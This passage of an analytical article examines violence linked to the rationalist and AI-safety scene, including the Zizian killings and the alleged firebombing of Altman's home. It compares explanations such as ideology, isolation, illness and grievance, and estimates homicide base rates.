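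This practical argument may not deter someone desperate enough to believe that his own attack will be the exception, so the groups also reject violence on principle. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI". PauseAI said that everyone deserves to be safe, including Altman and his family.

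Critics of AI companies also point out that the executives have made similar predictions. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) notes that Altman himself has spoken of possible mass unemployment and mass destruction. If such forecasts incite people, campaigners are not the only ones responsible. After the attack, Altman called for everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric", while granting that fear of AI was justified. He also at first linked the attack to a critical profile of him in *The New Yorker*. He called the profile "incendiary" but later took the word back. The published parts of the complaint do not mention the profile.

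Some violence and threats over AI have nothing to do with fear of extinction, and toning down talk of extinction would do little to prevent them. Days before the firebombing, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had backed a new data centre. Gibson found a note under his doormat reading "No data centers". Residents who oppose data centres usually complain about electricity bills and noise. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton group that tracks political violence, counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres.

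Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warns against treating groups that want regulation or a pause as if they wanted to destroy technology by force. He points to the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the nineteenth century. He says they turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about what the machines were doing to their lives. PauseAI similarly argues that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint.

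Moreno-Gama's case fits this argument poorly, because he had belonged to PauseAI's server for two years and peaceful campaigning did not hold his interest. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, does not blame the AI safety community for the attack but thinks it must work actively to prevent radicalisation. Rules against violent talk are only part of that work. Kirchner's colleagues knew where he lived and went to look for him, but the moderators who warned Moreno-Gama had only a screen name and a few messages. When he was told on Stop AI's forum that he could not talk about violence there, he left.

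## What the cases share, and the rival explanations

Almost everyone in these cases believed that something enormous depended on them, but only a few are accused of violence. The table compares the cases and adds Benton House, which Brennan counts as a high-demand group that stayed basically functional. It was the first rationalist group house and a way to recruit talented young rationalists.

| Case | Shared housing or isolation | Dominant leader | Intense psychological work | Extreme stakes | Drugs | Break with wider community | Violence |
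|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benton House | Shared house | None reported | Little | Yes | None reported | No | None reported |
| Circle around MIRI and CFAR, about 2017 | Some shared houses | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Some | Partial | One reported assault |
| Leverage Research | About half lived in its building | Founder, but teams ran themselves | Yes | Yes | Little reported | Gradual | None known |
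| Black Lotus | Festival camp | Yes | Yes | Dill's future achievements | Yes | Only after Dill's ban | Alleged abuse |
| Zizians | Boats, vans, trucks | Disputed | Yes, with lost sleep | Yes | Unclear | Open hostility | Six deaths |
| Stop AI (Kirchner) | No | No | None reported | Yes | None reported | Expelled from the group | One alleged assault |
| Moreno-Gama | Apparently alone | No | None reported | Yes | None reported | Never belonged | Alleged firebombing |

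"None reported" means only that interviewers and journalists have not described it.

### Which features separate the violent cases

Every case in the table involves extreme stakes, so the stakes cannot by themselves explain why some people turned to violence. Shared housing, a dominant leader and long psychological sessions cannot explain it on their own either, because each was present at Leverage or Black Lotus, where nobody is known to have died.

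The Zizians stand out for how angrily they broke away. Leverage's staff went to fewer rationalist parties, while LaSota and her friends blocked the exits of a CFAR reunion, sued the county whose deputies arrested them, and moved to a yard where nobody would know they were there. Zizian doctrine also gave followers a reason to fight when they could back down. Connection Theory, which dealt with unwanted habits, did not, and neither did Dill's teaching that people are selfish. But the Zizians are the only group in the table linked to killings, so anything else peculiar to them, such as veganism or living on boats, fits the evidence equally well.

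Moreno-Gama does not fit even this pattern. He has almost nothing in common with LaSota's circle except his view of the stakes, yet he is the one accused of attacking an AI executive's home. If the charges are true, a person can go as far as attempted murder without a shared household, a leader or a quarrel with the rationalists.

### Dangerous ideas

Academics who study abusive groups often treat a group's beliefs as excuses and attribute the real control to threats, sleep deprivation, isolation and manipulation. Most of the people Brennan interviewed stressed that their own groups were different. They thought that isolation had made things worse but that the core of the problem was what people believed.

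Brennan draws the same conclusion about the Zizians, and attributes both the 2022 attack on Lind and the Vermont shootout to a decision theory under which people should escalate whenever someone threatens them. Brennan assumes that the accused did what prosecutors allege, which no jury has decided. The argument from timing is stronger, because people in LaSota's circle had seriously and coherently defended the theory long before anyone had a weapon.

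Two habits that rationalists admire can make a bad idea more dangerous. One is "taking ideas seriously", which means working out everything that follows from a belief and acting on it. The other is "agency", which means pursuing a goal even if that requires doing something unusual or breaking rules. Enormous numbers of people have tested ordinary behaviour, but hardly anyone has tried living by a new decision theory. A mistake in such a theory that would be harmless in a doctoral thesis can therefore ruin lives when people act on it.

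Several interviewees also blamed consequentialism, the view that an act's outcome decides whether it is right. One warned that "'something, something dead babies' justifies an awful lot." Another, who knew the Zizians, thought huge stakes distort a person's sense of proportion. If someone believes every act affects the fate of the world, an argument about the washing-up feels momentous, and a gunfight with the police can feel no more extreme.

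Outsiders may underrate how sincerely people hold such beliefs. In *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley*, Leslie (2025) gives the example of the 1993 siege at Waco, Texas, where the FBI surrounded the Branch Davidians, an apocalyptic Christian group. He thinks negotiations broke down partly because the FBI could not quite believe that the members meant what they said about the end of the world.

The obvious objection is that thousands of people share the fear of AI and hurt nobody. This is normal for radical ideas, according to the scholarly book *Radicalization in Theory and Practice*, whose case studies include many people with radical views who never turn to violence.

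The choice of victims is a sharper test of whether fear of AI explains the violence. Robin Simcox, Britain's Commissioner for Countering Extremism, presented Holbrook's *Sacred violence* (2025) as proof that ideology directs violence. He wrote that a grievance can start with something as small as a cartoon, but ideology "determines who will suffer the violent consequences". By this standard, fear of AI explains the attack on Altman's home well but the other cases badly. The four people whom prosecutors accuse LaSota's associates of killing were a landlord, an associate's parents and a border agent, none of whom had any known part in developing AI.

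The rule against backing down better fits the killings of Lind and Maland, since Lind wanted his tenants out and Maland had stopped a car. It does not explain why anyone would kill Richard and Rita Zajko. Even in Lind's case, the eviction and his upcoming testimony are motives that don't depend on any theory.

The evidence that LaSota taught this rule is also weaker than many retellings suggest. Mojave attributes it to LaSota's circle. Read thought it sounded like LaSota but could not find it in her writing. The closest passage is probably her account of the abusive housemate, where she wondered whether she had a duty to stay.

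Leslie writes that Snyder, Brennan's main example of someone moved by ideas alone, never met LaSota. But Snyder had applied to marry Youngblut, so his case fits the view of Ellenberg and Kruglanski (2026) that researchers cannot separate ideology from social influence. They use this idea to explain why recent extremists are younger, act alone more often and radicalise online, but they have not yet tested their model directly. If they are right, it may be impossible to say whether the blog or his relationship with Youngblut influenced Snyder more.

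### Groups that turn inward

When Brennan asked interviewees about daily life in their groups, people from groups that went wrong described talking. One remembered "really tense ten-hour conversations" about whether someone who ate the last chip was planning to let the others down. Another compared the conversations to getting a friend through a terrible break-up by text message, "except for years". People from functional groups such as Benton House described learning to drive, finding a first programming job, helping someone immigrate and once scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok.

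Brennan concludes that rationalist groups do well when their work puts them in contact with the outside world, and badly when they spend their time in long conversations about psychology and each other. People can check whether a program works by running it, but they can't check that way whether a friend's hidden motives are selfish. Five hours of discussion can make even the smallest conflict feel profound and impossible to solve. People become ashamed of their own shortcomings and suspicious of outsiders who fall short.

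Isolation then removes the people who might disagree. Most of us judge whether a belief is reasonable partly by checking with those around us, so when four friends share a belief, it can seem as if everyone does. Leverage provided its researchers with meals and transport and even handled their post, and some found themselves helpless after they left. It was also reluctant to fire people, so someone who was a poor fit moved to another team, even if the work was harming them or they were harming others.

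To avoid such groups, Brennan advises people to keep their work, housing and therapy separate and to have several friends who are not rationalists. Brennan also suggests distrusting any long, abstract chain of reasoning, especially if it concludes that hurting someone is acceptable.

The comparison between Leverage's teams is the best evidence for this explanation. The teams had the same founder and started from the same psychological theory, yet those with practical tasks did much better, so beliefs alone cannot explain the difference. But people who were already troubled may have preferred the inward-looking teams. Brennan also interviewed only ten people from these groups and already knew how each group had turned out.

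This explanation has trouble accounting for the killings, because LaSota and Danielson's fleet was a practical project, and running a leaking tugboat involved plenty of contact with reality. Black Lotus members also built a large camp in the desert while their leader was allegedly abusing people. Perhaps the fleet's failure left LaSota's circle with more time to talk, but too little is known about their daily life to say. Even Brennan's interviewees disagreed. One described a typical group as ten friends who draw the blackout curtains, take drugs and discuss "the implications of the whatever", but did not think the Zizians were an example. Brennan is inclined to think they were.

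### Who joins

Some people may arrive already looking for a group like Leverage or the Zizians. Sociologists use the term "cultic milieu" for the loose world of people who distrust authority, want to work things out for themselves and enjoy knowledge that respectable society rejects. The same taste can lead one person to astrology and another to LessWrong, and some rationalists go on to chakras or demons. Rejected ideas are sometimes correct. Brennan points out that rationalists were among the first to warn about AI, and were right about Covid when others were still saying masks did not work.

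People who distrust experts can still defer to others. Jessica Taylor told Brennan that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." Brennan thinks the Sequences encourage this by seeming to promise that anyone who learns to think properly can become brilliant, happy and important to the future of humanity. Some readers then hope for a trustworthy authority who will perfect them and give them a part in the plan. They find ordinary people, and techniques they could have learned from a statistics course and a therapy workbook, so a leader who offers more may seem like the authority they hoped for.

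Many members of the groups that went wrong were also ill, traumatised, out of work or struggling to pay Bay Area rents, and many were transgender people whose families had cut them off. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows members of many such groups, told Brennan that people can have very good and very bad experiences in the same organisation. One major difference is whether they feel secure enough to object or leave.

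Mike Blume's case shows that vulnerability alone does not lead to a bad outcome. He was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, and he got out of bed by telling himself that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. His housemates helped him turn that belief into a skill, and he now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health. One of Brennan's interviewees thinks that rationalists did more for vulnerable people when the community was small, and later "pulled the ladder up behind them". Brennan is not convinced, because the early community failed some people and today's community supports many.

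A shortage of suitable work may add to the danger. People who believe AI will soon kill everyone, but who cannot get a job preventing it, may join any project that seems to help. The Nation reports that LaSota struggled to get hired even outside AI safety, at large companies such as Google. But if several hundred people apply for each AI safety job, as Prometheus was told, many applicants must be turned away, and almost none of them become violent.

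Vulnerability explains who gets hurt in these groups better than it explains who harms others. It also doesn't fit some of the people in the Zizian cases, such as Bauckholt, who had worked for well-known trading firms and could presumably have afforded to live wherever she liked.

### Illness and drugs

A psychotic person can come to see a remote danger as an immediate one, and drugs or lack of sleep can help bring on psychosis. Alexander blamed drugs for some of the breakdowns in the circle around Vassar, and Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to his lawyer. LaSota's friends deliberately went without proper sleep, so they may have formed some of their beliefs when they couldn't think clearly enough to judge them.

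The breakdowns around MIRI and CFAR suggest that this is not enough to cause violence. With one reported exception, the only people harmed were those who became ill. People at Black Lotus took drugs, in some cases allegedly under pressure, and nobody is known to have died. Nobody has published evidence that drugs played a large part in the Zizian cases.

Illness is also a poor explanation when several people act over years. One person's delusion might account for one attack, but prosecutors accuse five people of murder in three states. Judges have considered whether some defendants are fit to stand trial, but a person's condition in custody is weak evidence of their condition months or years earlier.

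*Beyond Pathology and Grievance*, a general account of the psychology of terrorism, concludes that mental illness, rational choice, social learning and grievance each explain only part of it. That is probably true of these cases too. But a theory that allows for every cause is hard to test, because almost any case will fit it.

### Exclusion and police force

LaSota's friends could describe the whole history as a series of blows from people with more power: CFAR's rejection, the arrests at the protest, Lind's attempt to evict his tenants and the surveillance in Vermont. Read writes that the first attack on Lind came a few days before officers were due to carry out the eviction.

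The sequence of events makes grievance a plausible cause, and LaSota's statement that she could never trust society again after her time in custody supports it. But some of the exclusion was a response to her earlier behavior. Salamon says she was physically afraid of LaSota in 2018, a year before the protest. Grievance against CFAR or the police also cannot explain the deaths in Pennsylvania, unless evidence emerges connecting Zajko's parents to one of those disputes.

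Brennan recommends staying on good terms with friends whose group is going wrong, talking to them about ordinary things and not making them defend the group. This might keep a sceptical friend in their lives. But including someone can also do harm, as when CFAR helped Dill to win people's trust by continuing to include him. The two lessons are compatible if organisers bar dangerous people from events while individual friends stay in touch with the followers.

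Moreno-Gama's alleged grievance was different. *Beyond Misuse* (2026), an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, distinguishes people who are angry about harm AI has already done, such as the loss of a job, from people who fear a catastrophe that has not happened. It argues that the second group will turn to violence only if they find the threat credible and believe that lawful ways of preventing it have failed. They may then choose targets whose loss would delay the technology. The article favors better governance over policing, and warns that treating opponents of AI as extremists could make violence more likely. It does not test this theory against data. The theory also does little to explain the Zizians, who are not accused of attacking anyone to slow AI down.

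### What research on violent religious movements predicts

Scholars prefer the term "new religious movement" for groups that the public calls cults, and have studied for decades why a few of them become violent. In 2025 the religion scholar David Mihalyfy applied this work to the Zizians. Mihalyfy, in *How Best to Explain Zizian-linked Violence?*, looks for three features that tend to occur together in violent groups:

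- **Millennialism:** members see themselves as people with a special part to play in the end of the world as we know it. He cites the group's veganism and its members' hope that a future AI would enforce it.
- **Totalism:** the group takes up members' whole lives, so strange behaviour can grow unchecked. He cites the boats, the yard in Vallejo and the trucks in Maryland.
- **Charismatic leadership:** someone without formal office depends on the group's reverence and has to keep renewing it. He cites LaSota's claim to be "double good".

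Mihalyfy adds that such groups become less stable when members leave, because those who go are often the sensible ones who held the others back. Danielson's departure in 2022, before the first deaths, fits this pattern. LaSota fits another of his warning signs, a leader who starts to disregard the law. She helped to abandon a polluting tugboat and then apparently faked her death while a criminal case was pending. Mihalyfy wrote before anyone had been charged with the Pennsylvania killings, and stressed that new evidence could prove his suggestions wrong. Some of them rest on allegations about LaSota that no court has tested.

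*Triggers of Violence in New Religious Movements* (Taylor and Struve, 2012), a thesis by two US Air Force officers, tried to turn such features into a warning system. It scored movements founded since the Second World War on ten attributes. Four were much more common in the violent movements: isolation, apocalyptic teachings, strict rules with high commitment, and "dramatic denouements", the sociologist David Bromley's term for a final confrontation after a conflict has escalated in stages. A charismatic leader was not one of the four, which agrees with the table of rationalist cases.

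The Zizians would probably score high on most of the four attributes. Leverage might score nearly as high on isolation and commitment, and its members thought the world's future depended on them, but it ended in a feud and a reorganisation. The dramatic denouement best separates the two groups, but it is hard to recognise until the confrontation has begun, so it offers little warning.

James Lewis, who edited a standard collection on the subject in 2011, knew from experience that such checklists often give false alarms. In the 1970s he belonged to 3HO, a movement that had a charismatic leader, expected a new age and controlled much of its members' lives, but never became violent.

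Violence is rare, and any checklist for predicting rare events is almost certain to raise false alarms. As an invented example, suppose that ten in every 1,000 intense, isolated groups will turn violent, and that a checklist flags nine of them. If it also wrongly flags a tenth of the other 990, that adds 99 harmless groups, so only nine of the 108 flagged groups, or one in 12, are dangerous.

Researchers also disagree about what kind of group the Zizians are. Molle's *Zizians, the rise of the vegan cult* describes a philosophical circle that became an organised network under LaSota's leadership. If she did direct it, the violence should have stopped once she was in custody. Reporters have not linked any killing to the group since her arrest in February 2025, but most of the other people accused are also in custody, so the lack of killings does not show whether she was directing them.

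### How unusual is the violence?

Five people connected with the Zizians face murder charges: Leatham, Dao, Zajko, Snyder and Youngblut. Whether that is a lot for the rationalist community depends mainly on its size.

In the past decade, the United States has had roughly six homicides a year for every 100,000 people. If each homicide had one killer, a community with the average rate would produce about 60 killers per 100,000 members in ten years.

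A low estimate of the community's size is 2,000, slightly more than the number of people who have been to one of CFAR's longer events. A high estimate is about 25,000. Nearly 6,000 people took part in Alexander's 2025 reader survey. If eight times as many read his blog regularly, and half of them live in the United States, he has about 24,000 American readers.

The national homicide rate may be too high a baseline. People with good education and incomes commit far fewer homicides than average, though most rationalists are fairly young men, who commit more. The table therefore also gives results for a fifth of the national rate, but the choice of a fifth is a guess.

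| | 2,000 people | 25,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Expected killers in ten years at the national rate | 1.2 | 15 |
| Expected killers at a fifth of that rate | 0.24 | 3 |
| People charged with murder | 5 | 5 |
| Number charged compared with number expected | 4 to 21 times as many | One-third to 1.7 times as many |

So the same five people can make rationalists look about 20 times as murderous as expected or less murderous than average.

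These comparisons also treat the five as independent. If they were, the chance of five or more killers where 0.24 are expected would be about one in 180,000, and the community would seem to have something badly wrong with it. But if the Zizians count as a single event, the chance of at least one such event is about 21%, so a community of that size could easily have such a decade through bad luck. At the national rate the chance is 70%, and with 25,000 people it is at least 95% at either rate.

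Counting the accused as either five independent cases or a single event is not quite fair. They knew one another or had friends in common, but prosecutors describe four separate attacks over more than two years. Counting them as one event also hides the fact that most communities never produce a group like this.

The definition of a rationalist affects the number of killers as well as the size of the community. Leatham had been to CFAR events, but Zajko only started talking to LaSota in 2022, and Snyder may have been mostly a reader. A count limited to workshop participants should probably leave out most of the five. If LessWrong readers count too, five may be too low, because a reader who killed someone in a drunken argument would probably never appear in an article about rationalists. People are also doing this calculation because the killings made the news, and almost any small community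 looks dangerous if someone picks it out for that reason.

The figures are much clearer for LaSota's circle. Suppose 30 people belonged to it at one time or another, which is more than the highest estimate Mihalyfy mentions for residents of the yard in Vallejo (22). At the national rate, we would expect 0.018 killers among 30 people in a decade. Five is about 280 times that number. Even if only one of the five is guilty, the rate is still more than 50 times the national one. Whatever went wrong was concentrated in this small circle, and we can learn very little about it from an average for all rationalists.

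Killings are also a poor measure of the other harm in these cases. One of Brennan's interviewees suspects that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional", and that abuse attracts more attention when it comes with an elaborate philosophy. That may be true, but nobody has compared rates of abuse or psychosis among rationalists with those in a similar population.

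### Is the whole community a cult?

Critics who compare the wider movement to a cult or a religion mean different things by the comparison. Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard, argues in his 2024 book *Tech Agnostic* that technology as a whole has become a religion, with its own doctrines and apocalypse. His argument includes investors and executives who have never read LessWrong. It concerns what technology means to people, so it does not show that a group controls its members.

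Read argues more narrowly that rationalism attracts and trains people who are easy to recruit. LessWrong describes its ideal user as curious, eager to improve, willing to change their mind and unafraid of weird conclusions. Read considers each of these qualities good on its own, but says that together they describe someone who feels inadequate, wants company and is "endlessly persuadable by sophistry". Such a person has given up the useful defence of dismissing an argument because it sounds nuts. He thinks the movement has less in common with the Enlightenment than with Californian self-improvement programmes such as Scientology and est.

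Read is right that a person who must either refute an argument or live by it is at the mercy of anyone who can argue well. But most LessWrong users are not as persuadable as he suggests. Nearly all of them rejected neoreaction after years of debate, and most of those who discussed Roko's basilisk thought it was wrong. Still, Read calls the movement a breeding ground for cults, which can be true even if most members never join one.

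Rationalists and their friends usually reply that the word "cult" is too vague to settle anything. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Cults and Social Needs* (2021), host Spencer Greenberg suggests that people have five to ten traits in mind and call a group "cult-y" once it has three or four. He says rationalists obviously have one, strong beliefs that most of society does not share. His guest Alice Mottola, who has long studied such groups, rejects the label for rationalists. She quotes a theorist's remark that "cult" means something like "a religion I don't like".

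Brennan answers that the leader, Yudkowsky, has kept his distance from the community's houses and organisations, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and discourages isolation. He rarely tells his fans to do anything except read his fiction. But Brennan also reports that several interviewees thought the Sequences contain the raw material for a cult, and Salamon has said something similar about the belief that AI will either save or kill everyone.

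The community as a whole scores low on the features in the table, except for the stakes. Most LessWrong users have never been to a meetup, and they can stop using the site whenever they like. The label is more plausible for the minority who live, work and date among other rationalists. But most of them have belonged to a scene with many rival groups, where members constantly criticise one another in public.

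Calling a group a cult has practical effects. ReligionLink, a guide for journalists who cover religion, cites the scholar Megan Goodwin's warning that the label can mark members as "legitimate targets of state surveillance and violence". American police have begun to treat the Zizians as part of a larger threat. WIRED's *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* (2026) describes a New York police intelligence assessment that discusses them alongside possible unrest over AI. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried* adds that other intelligence centres have been monitoring town halls and budget meetings that residents attend.

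According to WIRED, the New York analysts warned that "paranoid views regarding AI" might spread after the Zizians' trial. They said the group believed that a godlike AI is imminent and that people should devote themselves to "ensuring its compliance with human morality". More than a year earlier, Read had used the same phrase in his newsletter to describe what ordinary rationalists believe.
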